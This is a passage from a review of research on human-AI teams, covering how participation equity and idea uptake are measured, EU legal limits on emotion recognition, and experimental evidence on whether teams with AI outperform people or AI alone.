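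Existing studies cannot easily be combined to supply that test. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 papers on human-AI teams into five types, ranging from one person with an assistant to groups of near-equals, and questions whether findings transfer between them. If a study of a "teammate" finds more trust than a study of a "tool", the agents probably behaved differently too, so the label may not explain the difference. The workplace study has the same limitation because every team had a sociable, proactive agent. The agent's needless comments would have wasted the developers' morning whether it was called a teammate or a tool.

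An experiment could separate the effect of calling an agent a teammate from the effect of letting it post on its own initiative. Researchers would randomly assign project teams to an agent called either "the design tool" or "your teammate". Under each name, half of the agents would answer only when asked, and the other half would also post unprompted. The model, its tone and its knowledge would stay the same. The researchers would plant an error in the agent's advice, record which teams caught it, and ask members to divide the responsibility for any failure. They would also measure how quickly people answered one another's requests for help. The project should last several weeks, because the label's effect may fade as people get to know the agent.

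If teams caught fewer errors when the same agent was called a "teammate", the label itself would be harmful. If proactive agents caused the same problems under either name, renaming them would not help, and designers would have to change when the agents speak and what they are allowed to do. The label might also matter only for proactive agents, in which case renaming those agents, but not quiet ones, could reduce misplaced trust.

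## How fairness and performance in a mixed team are measured

A researcher's conclusion about whether an AI teammate made a discussion fairer can depend on whether they count the AI as a speaker, whether they count messages or words, and whether they check what happened to the ideas people raised. Choi and Nixon use the term "inclusion analytics" for several measures, which cover participation equity, epistemic equity and "affective climate", or how far the tone of a discussion makes people feel safe and respected. Software calculates all of them from the transcript, so they can show things that happened during the discussion that a survey at the end might miss.

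### How evenly people talk

The Inequality of Participation index (IP) measures how unevenly members contribute to a discussion, from 0 when all members contribute equally to 1 when one person does all the talking. It adapts the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The Gini coefficient can't reach 1 in a small group (its maximum for three people is 2/3), so IP rescales it.

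To calculate IP, a researcher lists the speakers from quietest to most talkative, keeps a running total of their shares, and compares it with the running total for a perfectly equal team:

IP = [(1/n) × Σ(Eᵢ − Oᵢ)] ÷ [½ × (1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of speakers and i is a position in the list. Oᵢ is the share of all words that the first i speakers wrote. Eᵢ is the share they would have written if everyone had contributed equally, which is i/n. Σ is the sum of the differences over all positions.

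The formula printed in Choi and Nixon's paper lacks the ½. Suppose one of three people does all the talking. The running totals are 0, 0 and 1, instead of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the differences add up to 1, and a third of that is 1/3. Dividing by 2/3, as in the printed formula, gives only 1/2 for a team that should score 1. The result is the same for a team of any size. *What metrics of participation balance predict outcomes of collaborative learning* (Asano, Maidment and colleagues, 2024) includes the ½. The omission is probably a misprint, because Choi and Nixon report averages of 0.54 and 0.64, which their printed formula could not produce.

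Now take two teams, each with two humans and an AI that writes 600 words.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Words by the quieter human | 200 | 50 |
| Words by the other human | 200 | 350 |
| Words by the AI | 600 | 600 |
| IP with the AI counted | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| IP for the humans only | 0 | 0.75 |

In Team A, the shares are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the running totals are 0.2, 0.4 and 1. With equal shares, the running totals would be 0.333, 0.667 and 1. The shortfalls are therefore 0.133, 0.267 and 0, which add up to 0.4. Dividing that sum by 3 gives 0.133, and dividing again by ½ × 2/3 gives 0.40. In Team B, the running totals are 0.05, 0.4 and 1, the shortfalls add up to 0.55, and the same steps give 0.55.

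With the AI left out, Team A's humans each wrote half the words, so the team's IP is 0. Team B's humans wrote 12.5% and 87.5%. The first running total is 0.125, which is 0.375 below the 0.5 that equal shares would give. Half of 0.375 is 0.1875, and dividing that by ½ × ½ gives an IP of 0.75. With two or three speakers, IP always equals the largest share minus the smallest, so it can also be calculated that way.

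Researchers need to report how evenly team members contributed both with and without the AI. When the AI is included, the two teams look fairly similar, even though one human in Team B wrote seven times as much as the other. Counting only the humans shows that gap, but it also makes Team A look perfectly balanced, even though the AI wrote 60% of the discussion.

Studies should also report how much the humans wrote in total, because two people who write ten words each get a perfect IP score of 0. Team B's IP would be 0.75 whether the quiet person was a woman or a man, so a study of gender also has to report each person's share.

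### Which talk predicts learning

Asano and colleagues tested whether it matters which talk the index includes. In two studies, pairs of undergraduates talked to a robot called Emma to teach it to solve school mathematics problems. The first study took place over Zoom and the second in person, and the researchers analysed 13 pairs from each. Each student took a test alone before and after the session.

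In the first study, no measure of balance was significantly related to learning when the researchers included the robot's turns. But when they counted only what the students said to each other, pairs who shared the words more evenly learned more. A higher IP means less balance, and its correlation with the final score, after adjusting for the first test, was −0.74 in the first study and −0.89 in the second.

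In the second study, removing the robot's own words was not enough, and the correlation was practically zero when the researchers still included what students said to the robot. The same problem could arise in a team chat. If someone writes 200 words of instructions to an AI, those words are not part of a discussion with a colleague, so a third version of IP, calculated only from messages between humans, would be useful.

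Balance in the number of turns did not predict learning. Two people in conversation mostly alternate, so they take nearly the same number of turns, and "Okay" counts the same as a full explanation. In the two least balanced pairs of the first study, one student gave long explanations and the other tended to answer with a word like "Yeah". In more balanced pairs, students were likely to build on what their partner had said.

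These correlations are remarkably strong for such small samples, and larger studies would probably find weaker ones. The first study compared 60 combinations of formula, unit and type of talk, so some were likely to look significant by chance. The second study tested a shorter list chosen in advance. Nobody assigned pairs to talk evenly, and two students who both understand the problem may find it easier to share the discussion. The studies give a good reason to separate human talk from talk with a machine, but they don't show that balance causes learning.

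### How messages relate to one another

IP gives a good suggestion and a joke the same weight if they are the same length. Group Communication Analysis (GCA) also compares what messages mean. Dowell, Nixon and Graesser (2018) developed it in *Group Communication Analysis* to identify the roles people take on in online discussions, such as leading or following.

The software first converts each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The original version does this with latent semantic analysis, an older technique that identifies related words from how they occur across a large collection of documents. The similarity of two messages is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the messages have the same meaning and about 0 if they have nothing in common. The software then compares each message with the ones shortly before it and records who wrote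 them.

| Measure | What the software calculates | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | A person's share of the messages, minus an equal share | The person posts less often than others |
| Responsivity | How similar the person's messages are to others' recent ones | The person does not follow up on what others say |
| Social impact | How similar others' next messages are to the person's | Others do not follow up on what the person says |
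| Internal cohesion | How similar the person's messages are to their own recent ones | The person has no consistent line of thought |
| Newness | How much of a message's meaning was absent from all earlier messages | The person repeats what the team already knows |
| Communication density | The amount of meaning per word | The person is wordy |

Suppose Ana suggests checking a sensor's voltage, Ben answers that the datasheet gives it as 5 volts, and Chloe asks who is free on Friday. Ben's reply raises his responsivity and Ana's social impact. Chloe's message raises neither measure, although its content is new. If the three are the whole team and Chloe sends 12 of its 60 messages, her participation score is her share of 0.20 minus an equal share of 0.33, or −0.13.

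Dowell and colleagues expect productive members to have moderate internal cohesion, because someone with a very high score may just be repeating one point.

Two of the measures need care when one speaker is an AI. Participation counts messages, so an agent that posts a few very long ones appears to contribute little. Communication density tends to fall as messages get longer, whatever their quality, so a wordy agent's low score is partly due to length. The software adds up the word vectors and divides the length of the resulting vector by the number of words. Because the vectors point in different directions, their sum grows more slowly than the word count. If every word were unrelated to the others, a 16-word message would score half as much as a 4-word one.

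### Whose ideas and manners catch on

Choi and Nixon wanted a more direct measure of epistemic equity. Everyone in a team that is ranking survival items talks about oxygen and water, so their messages resemble one another even when nobody is listening. The researchers therefore measure idea uptake in three steps:

1. The software calculates how similar a message is, on average, to what other members write within the next four messages.
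2. It calculates how similar the same message is to others' messages drawn at random from elsewhere in the conversation.
3. It subtracts the second figure from the first.

If a suggestion has an average similarity of 0.50 to the replies that follow and 0.38 to the random messages, its uptake is 0.12. The 0.38 comes from the shared topic, so only the 0.12 is evidence that people were responding to the suggestion.

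People also accept ideas without repeating them, so a separate score counts endorsements such as "good idea" or "makes sense". An endorsement counts as 1 in the first message after the idea, 0.7 in the second and 0.49 in the third. The software searches for phrases on a fixed list, which includes common words such as "right" and "great" that people can use without endorsing anything.

Politeness uptake measures whether others respond to politeness with similar politeness. The software detects 11 types of marker, including thanks, apologies, greetings and hedges such as "maybe". It then compares the mix of markers in one message with the mix in the next few messages from others. The score is undefined if the first message has no markers, and zero if it has some but the replies have none.

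This is a crude way to measure respect. If one student writes "Sorry, I misread it" and another answers "Thanks for checking", the score is zero, because an apology and thanks are different types of marker. "Maybe you should learn to read" counts as polite because of the "maybe". Even a perfect measure of politeness would not show that a team is psychologically safe, because people can be courteous to a colleague who is afraid to disagree with them.

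### Testing the measures

Choi and Nixon tested the measures on conversations in which they knew who was being excluded. They had GPT-5.2 simulate teams of three students doing the moon survival exercise. In some conversations, they told it to treat all three students alike. In others, they told it to make the third student quiet or impolite, or to have the others ignore that student's ideas. They also applied the measures to 74 real teams from their classroom experiment.

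| Teams | IP by messages | IP by words |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, balanced | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Simulated, one quiet member | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Real, three humans | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Real, two humans and an AI | 0.20 | 0.64 |

Every simulated team with a quiet member scored higher on IP than every balanced team. This was an easy test, because the quiet student sent only about 5 of roughly 80 messages, but it confirms that the index works as intended.

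The measure of idea uptake failed its test because the student whose ideas the others were supposed to ignore scored about the same as the other two on both similarity and endorsement. The simulated teammates often repeated an idea in order to dismiss it, which made their messages similar to it. They also said "yeah" so often that everyone seemed to receive endorsements. The simulation may be partly at fault, because real people can ignore an idea by saying nothing about it. But real teams also reject ideas out loud, so a measure of epistemic equity has to distinguish rejection from adoption.

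Politeness uptake worked as designed, averaging about 0.35 for everyone in the balanced conversations. When the third student was impolite, the other two students' scores fell to about 0.2, and the impolite student had no score. A low score can therefore indicate that others did not return a person's politeness, rather than that the person was rude.

In the real teams, words were much less evenly spread when one member was an AI, while the difference for messages was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). But these measures counted the AI as a speaker, and Choi and Nixon note that it wrote nearly four times as many words as a human on average. At four to one, a team whose two humans wrote equal amounts would still have an IP of 0.50, well above the 0.39 for all-human teams. The published averages therefore show that the AI wrote a lot, but not how evenly the humans shared the rest.

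Within the mixed teams, human messages had higher idea uptake than the AI's (0.11 against 0.05) and more endorsement (0.84 against 0.25). Politeness uptake did not differ significantly. Choi and Nixon suggest that people often accepted the AI's contributions without discussing them. The AI also praised the humans, which raised their endorsement scores, but they rarely praised it in return.

If an AI agent praises and repeats everything a woman says, her uptake may look high even though her human colleagues ignore her. Researchers should therefore calculate uptake by humans and by the AI separately, just as they should calculate IP with and without the AI.

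Until automatic measures improve, people have to do some of the measuring by reading transcripts. They can list every proposal, record who made it first, and check whether it reached the final design and who got the credit. This is slow. The readers may also share the team's prejudices, so they should see neutral labels instead of names. An AI could help, but it may be biased too, and someone would have to check its judgements against human ones.

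### What counts as better performance

The most obvious measure of performance is the quality of what the team produces, such as a design or a ranking. That may be enough for an employer, but in education the product is mainly a means for students to learn, and a better product does not always mean more learning. Suppose students who design a sensor with an AI score 80 for the design, while students who work without it score 70. If the first group then improves by 2 points on a test taken alone and the second by 15, the group with the better design has learned less.

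Measuring learning requires testing each person without AI before and after the project. Dowell and colleagues had 840 psychology students take a ten-question quiz on personality disorders before and after a twenty-minute group chat. The first test must also leave room for improvement. Students in Asano and colleagues' studies already averaged 75% and 83% on the first test, so many could improve only a little.

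Researchers sometimes judge a team's performance by its discussion rather than its result. Dowell and colleagues defined group performance as the share of the conversation that was about the assigned topic. This measure is usefully separate from the individual quiz scores, but a team can stay on topic and still reach a bad decision. An AI that never strays from the topic would also raise the score by posting more.

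Even when everyone agrees on the measure, "the AI helped" can mean either augmentation, where humans with AI outperform humans alone, or synergy, where the combined team also outperforms the AI alone. The following scores are invented.

| Humans alone | AI alone | Humans with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 80 | Augmentation and synergy |
| 60 | 75 | 70 | Augmentation only |
| 60 | 50 | 55 | Neither |

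In the second row, the team scored 10 points higher than the humans alone but 5 points lower than the AI alone. If only the quality of the work matters, it would be better to let the AI work alone. There may still be good reasons to include people, because they have to learn, take responsibility or live with the decision.

A test for synergy therefore needs three conditions, and the AI working alone must have the same information and time as the AI in the team. The result applies only to the model tested. If a newer model scores 85 alone, a team that scores 80 no longer shows synergy, even if its members work exactly as before.

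### Making a fair comparison

The most common flaw in comparisons of human and mixed teams is changing two things at once. Many studies compare teams of three humans with teams of two humans and an AI. The mixed team gains an AI but also loses a person, along with that person's knowledge and conversation.

Suppose pairs of humans score 60, pairs with an AI score 68 and human trios score 70. Adding an AI to a pair raises its score by 8 points, while using an AI in place of a third person lowers the score by 2. Researchers who studied only the last two kinds of team would conclude that AI makes teams slightly worse. A university deciding whether to give existing teams an AI needs to compare teams with the same number of humans, while one deciding whether an AI can fill an empty place needs the comparison with a full human team. The best design includes pairs and trios, each with and without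 AI.

The number of humans also affects how they communicate. A person in a trio has two people to respond to, while a person in a pair with an AI has only one. If humans exchange fewer messages in the pair, having one fewer person may be the cause. Alsobay and Córdova avoided this problem in their experiments with facilitators by keeping the number of participants the same with and without AI.

Teams without AI may also need the information or reminders that the AI gives. If the agent has extra information, some human teams should get the same information on paper, which did not happen in the experiment with the chatbot Alex. If the agent reminds people to share what they know, other teams should get a written reminder, as teams in Alsobay's study did. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a team benefited from the AI itself or from the information or reminder.

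A study of equity must also report results separately for the people the agent is meant to help. An agent could raise average participation by encouraging men who were already fairly talkative, while the only woman in each team spoke less. Researchers should record both who is underrepresented in the field and who is outnumbered in the team, because the two conditions may have different effects. They must also let team members see the cues about one another that cause unequal treatment, which random nicknames hide.

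Such comparisons need many teams because members of a team influence one another. Ten messages from one discussion therefore provide less evidence than one from each of ten discussions. Choi and Nixon compared individual messages when they tested uptake, and Choi and colleagues did the same for the types of words people used. The significance tests in both papers therefore probably overstate how certain the differences are.

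If a study compares one score per team, it needs about 64 teams in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With 37 in each, as in the classroom experiment, the difference has to be about two-thirds of a standard deviation for the same chance. Testing whether AI helps teams with a lone woman more than other teams takes about four times as many teams as detecting the AI's average effect, even if the two differences are equally large.

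The people who score the work should not know which teams had AI. Removing names is not enough, since AI-assisted work is often longer and more polished, which can give it away. Researchers can set a word limit and a standard format, then ask the scorers to guess which teams used AI. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the scoring was not blind. Several people should score each piece of work because individual ratings can vary widely, as they did at Procter & Gamble.

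Finally, the same teams should meet several times. In one twenty-minute session, people are still finding out what the agent can do, and a quiet member has little time to gain or lose standing. Over a semester, the novelty wears off and errors accumulate. Removing the agent for the last session would be especially useful. According to expectation states theory, a newcomer's status remains part of the team's structure after the newcomer leaves. If colleagues have learned to take a woman's ideas seriously by working with the agent, they should continue to do so without it, and if they stop, the team has become dependent on the agent.

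### Limits on monitoring what people say

All these measures require a record of what people said, and managers could also use it to rank employees, which the men in Duan's interviews wanted to rule out. Reporting only team-level results offers little protection in a small team. For example, two colleagues who learn that their IP is 0.75 both know which of them was quiet. Grading people on their scores would also make the scores unreliable, because anyone could change theirs by adding words to a message.

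European law restricts emotion monitoring more strictly. Since February 2025, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* quotes the ban, which makes exceptions only for medical or safety reasons.

The wording does not limit the ban to any type of data, but the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban therefore does not cover systems that infer emotions from written text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited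 AI practices part II*. *Teaching without emotions* reaches the same conclusion for education. The guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could interpret the ban differently.

The ban therefore does not cover word counts, GCA or idea uptake in a text chat, or software that infers frustration from a student's words. It does cover software that infers frustration from typing rhythm, because the guidelines treat keystrokes as biometric data, as HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports.

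In spoken meetings, software may transcribe the words and analyse the text. It may also detect a raised voice, but inferring anger from that voice counts as emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of a call centre that judges customers' feelings from their tone, pitch and volume. This is legal with customers, but an employer could not legally do the same to its staff in a team meeting. A classroom agent in the EU that inferred boredom from a pupil's posture would probably be illegal. An agent that studied faces to work out who wanted to speak might also be illegal, because the definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions.

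The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university could not rely on that exemption if it later used its research tool to manage ordinary classes, or if it bought a commercial emotion detector for an experiment.

Analysing text may be legal but unreliable. *Recital 44*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the Act's restrictions partly by the fact that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The same is true of writing. A short reply may signal annoyance in one student and limited English in another, and a system that confuses the two could penalise the people it was meant to include.

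Text analysis of chat records is also subject to data protection law. Software that evaluates students' learning or employees' performance may count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which brings extra obligations. The EU has postponed the dates when the obligations for high-risk systems take effect (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*).

Reporting results by subgroup is also difficult because it requires personal information. European data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity and health, but not on gender. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows more organisations to use this protected data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, but only in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. This permission does not obviously cover a study of whether human colleagues ignore one another, so researchers may need participants' explicit consent.

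Consent is harder to arrange for a team than for an individual. If one of three students refuses, the researchers can delete her messages, but the other two students' responsivity and social impact scores would then be wrong, because they were replying to her. Their replies might also reveal what she said. The safest course is to leave the whole team out of the analysis but still let it use the same tools as everyone else, so that refusing doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage.

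## Do teams with an AI member perform better?

For several years, the best summary of experiments on working with AI was a discouraging one, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, people received an AI's advice and then made the final decision. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

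The experiments used different kinds of scores, such as accuracy and writing quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every difference into standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which is called augmentation. They did not achieve synergy, which would mean outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone, because they fell 0.23 short of whichever was better.

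The table shows how the shortfall varied. A positive figure means synergy.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI when alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when alone | −0.54 |

The positive result for creative work came from only 34 of the 370 comparisons and could be due to chance, although it differed statistically significantly from the result for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two decisions.

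In one research team's results, people and an AI working together beat either alone on a task where the people were more accurate than the AI, but not on one where they were less accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. People who cannot recognise a fake review have little basis for overruling the AI, and they often make the result worse when they do.

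### Did people have a chance to learn?

In October 2026, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, called this verdict "overly pessimistic". For the underlying paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues went back to the 74 papers that Vaccaro's team had used, rather than running a new experiment, and recorded whether participants had any opportunity to learn.

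The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. Without feedback, people cannot find out which cases the AI handles badly, or whether their own doubts about its advice are justified.

| Conditions | Comparisons | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
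| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explained its advice, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explained its advice, feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but someone who has seen similar explanations turn out wrong will be more careful.

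The reanalysis weakens the earlier conclusion but does not overturn it. Both positive estimates are consistent with no synergy, and the 24 comparisons with explanations and feedback come from only four papers. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The reanalysis does show that the earlier average is based mostly on people who never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

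Engineering teams don't always get quick feedback on an AI's advice. Students can measure a circuit the same afternoon and learn something about the AI's advice on which resistor to use, but they may not know for a year whether a research question it recommended was good. Berger, Burton and colleagues caution that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

### The same pattern with generative AI

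Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis could classify or predict but not hold a conversation. Vaccaro's team thought generative AI might do better because creative tasks had looked more promising. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with only generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The gap was 0.20 after the researchers removed outlying experiments.

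AI agents found the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models. Still, two largely separate sets of studies had results in the same direction. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the studies that divided the work may have had other advantages.

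Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, report a clear exception in which people working with GPT-4o outperformed both people working alone and the model alone. They analysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 71%. Chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points. Chatting with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored only 39% alone, still raised people's accuracy by about 16 points.

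Copying cannot explain all of this gain, because people also improved on questions that the AI got wrong on its own. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to another experiment, in which 1,621 people received written AI advice but could not reply to it. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. In a conversation, people can question a step or supply a missing idea, but they can only accept or reject fixed advice. The two experiments also used different tasks and models, so the comparison does not prove that conversation caused the difference.

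The same data suggest that working well with AI is partly a separate skill. People who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but the correlation was at most about 0.64. Those whose prompts showed more awareness of what information the AI had or needed gained more from it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. The weakest solvers gained most, which narrowed the gap in ability by about 59%. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, by contrast, less experienced employees did not gain more than experienced ones.

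### Advertisements made with an AI partner

Comparing a person with an AI does little to show whether an AI can replace a colleague. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) tested this replacement in October 2024 by randomly assigning 2,234 people in the United States to work with either another person or an AI agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report, and together the pairs made 11,024.

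The GPT-4o agent was much closer to a teammate than the chat tool at Procter & Gamble. It could see the shared workspace, and the program prompted it every ten seconds to decide whether to act. It could send messages, rewrite text, and choose or generate images, but only the human could submit an advertisement. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person, though nearly 95% of those with an AI partner guessed correctly.

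Ju and Aral found that people with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per person than people in human pairs. Each person with an AI partner made about 5.8, while a pair of humans made about 7.6, or 3.8 each. Replacing one person in a pair with an AI therefore cut the team's output by 24% but halved the number of people. Human pairs also had to agree before submitting, which may have slowed them down.

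On a seven-point scale, evaluators rated the text of AI-assisted advertisements 0.32 points higher, but the images 0.14 points lower. The AI-assisted texts resembled one another more. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where people saw them nearly five million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did equally well in clicks, cost per click and reading time.

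Ju and Aral argue that this tie hides a real benefit, because better text attracted more clicks. They estimate that the better text raised the click rate by about 1%. Since about 0.14% of views led to a click, that is only one or two extra clicks per 100,000 views.

Ju and Aral found that participants sent 56% more messages to an AI partner than to a human one. More of the messages were about the task, and fewer were friendly or emotional. Participants made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves, often telling the AI what to change instead. Participants who focused on the task when talking to the AI tended to produce better advertisements. However, Ju and Aral did not assign communication styles, so more capable participants may have given clearer instructions.

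No one in the experiment worked alone, and someone who did might also have produced 5.8 advertisements. The 50% figure therefore shows that working with an AI partner took less human time than working with a second person, but it doesn't show that the AI made anyone faster.

### Human pairs have more varied ideas

Human pairs had an advantage over human-AI pairs in a study at Penn State. Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues randomly assigned participants to 68 human pairs and 72 pairs of a person and GPT-4o. The study's preprint, *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, describes two tasks: inventing unusual uses for everyday objects and writing short stories. Partners took turns, so neither could do everything.

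Pairs with AI listed about 12 uses per object, compared with 10 for human pairs, and their ideas at first seemed more original. But Beaty told McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, that the AI's ideas were about 13 words long, while people's were about three. Once the researchers accounted for length, the AI pairs' advantage in originality disappeared. The human pairs' ideas were also more varied, and this difference grew as they kept working together.

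Participants' own ideas were less varied when their partner was an AI, so the AI repeating itself was not the only cause of the difference. Lai suggests that participants may have been less engaged. Another possibility is that a long, finished answer gives a partner less to build on than a three-word suggestion.

A second experiment had a similar result. Min Tang's team gave 202 university students in Germany creative tasks to do with a human partner, ChatGPT or Google, according to BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows*. The human pairs' ideas were more original than those of people using either tool (Dolan, 2025).

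These findings are more consistent with Ju and Aral's than they first appear. In both experiments, people working with an AI produced plenty of text, but the results were less varied. The advertising experiment rewarded producing many good texts, so the AI looked useful. The Penn State researchers measured originality and variety, where GPT-4o was weaker. An engineering team needs variety when it is looking for possible mechanisms at the start of a project, but much less when it writes the report.

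### A spacecraft with a disguised pilot

The most negative result comes from a physical coordination task. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third speed. Ten teams consisted of three people. In the other twelve, two people flew with "Alice", which the researchers introduced as an advanced AI.

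Teams with Alice passed through significantly fewer rings. Their members talked less often and more briefly, pressed their controls more and had wider pupils, a sign of arousal. There was no gap in performance on the easiest rings, but there was a significant one on smaller rings, which required closer coordination.

Alice was in fact a human expert speaking through a voice changer. The experiment therefore suggests that people may coordinate worse when they think a teammate is an AI, even if that teammate is skilled. It did not test how well any AI can fly.

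Other differences could also explain the result. Alice always controlled the speed, using a keyboard and an ordinary monitor, whereas members of the human teams wore headsets and used handheld controllers. The researchers tested the human teams in one phase and recruited new people for the teams with Alice in another, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of team. The human teams did better even in rounds where nobody was allowed to speak, so reduced conversation cannot fully explain the result.

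All teams met three times on different days. Participants came to trust Alice more and rated it about as helpful as a human pilot. Yet the difference in performance was significant in the second and third sessions but not the first, so people can evidently grow comfortable with a teammate without learning to coordinate with it.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | AI | What the researchers compared | Result with AI |
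|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Mostly not generative | People with AI and the better of the two alone | Worse |
| *AutoAnalysis* | Generative AI, various models | People with AI and the better of the two alone | Worse |
| Riedl and Weidmann | GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B | People with AI, people alone and AI alone | Better |
| Ju and Aral | GPT-4o | One person with AI and two people | More per person, less per team |
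| *Creative or Uncreative Partner* | GPT-4o | One person with AI and two people | Less varied ideas |
| Qin and colleagues | None (a disguised human) | Two people with "AI" and three people | Worse |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared the team with (third column). The same human-AI pair could do better than one person but worse than two people or the AI alone. The last three studies all put an AI in a human's place, so they can't show whether an existing team would gain by adding one. The Procter & Gamble experiment and the one by Córdova and colleagues added AI to teams without removing anyone, and their results were mixed.

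Results also depended on the task. An AI partner did best when the product was mostly text or the questions had definite answers. It did worse when variety mattered, and the supposed AI did worst when people had to adjust to one another within seconds. Student projects usually involve all of these kinds of work at different stages, so an average across tasks would be a poor guide to whether an AI helps with them.

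Whether time to learn helps is harder to assess. The reanalysis suggests that people use AI better once they can see when it fails, but three sessions with Alice did not help. The pilots could see whether the team had succeeded at each ring, but not whose action had caused a failure. A student who tests an AI's calculation learns whether that particular calculation is right. None of these experiments followed a team for a semester.

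Teams may also need rules for working together. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions in which teams with simulated human members worked on data analysis tasks. Adding members sometimes lowered performance. Teams, especially those of three, did better when they shared a record of the work and a designated member had to approve certain actions. Simulated people may be easier to organise than real ones, but the result agrees with the better scores for divided work in *AutoAnalysis*.

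### What stronger models change

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Ju and Aral acknowledge that weaknesses such as poor image selection may fade. But a stronger AI can make synergy rarer even as it makes people more productive, because it makes fewer errors for people to correct and gives more right answers that they might change to wrong ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a person and an AI each answer the same 100 questions, and the person then decides whose answer to use. Alone, she gets 60 right whichever AI she works with, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She overrules the AI two times out of three when only she is right, and one time in six when only the AI is right.

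| Out of 100 questions | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right when alone | 60 | 90 |
| Only the person right | 24 | 6 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 36 |
| Errors she corrects | 16 | 4 |
| Right answers she spoils | 4 | 6 |
| Right together | 72 | 88 |

With the weaker AI, the person and the AI together get 72 right, 12 more than either gets alone. With the stronger AI, they get 88, which is 28 more than the person gets alone but 2 fewer than the AI gets alone. Her judgement is the same in both cases, but to match the stronger AI she would have to overrule it much more selectively.

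Creative work may be following the same trend. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports an average creativity score of 0.28 for teams of three GPT-4.1 agents and 0.16 for teams of three people. The AI teams' ideas were rated more novel and more useful. A team of people with an AI could therefore be more creative than people alone but less creative than a team of agents.

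People and AI can still do better together than either alone when they make different mistakes. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that combined diagnoses from several people and several AI models were the most accurate, because people and AI often made different errors. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* describes a formula that weights human and machine judgements by confidence and can outperform both, even where the AI is already better than people. Such methods work best if people record their own answers first. They suit estimates and diagnoses, but not tasks such as bridge design, where answers can't be averaged.

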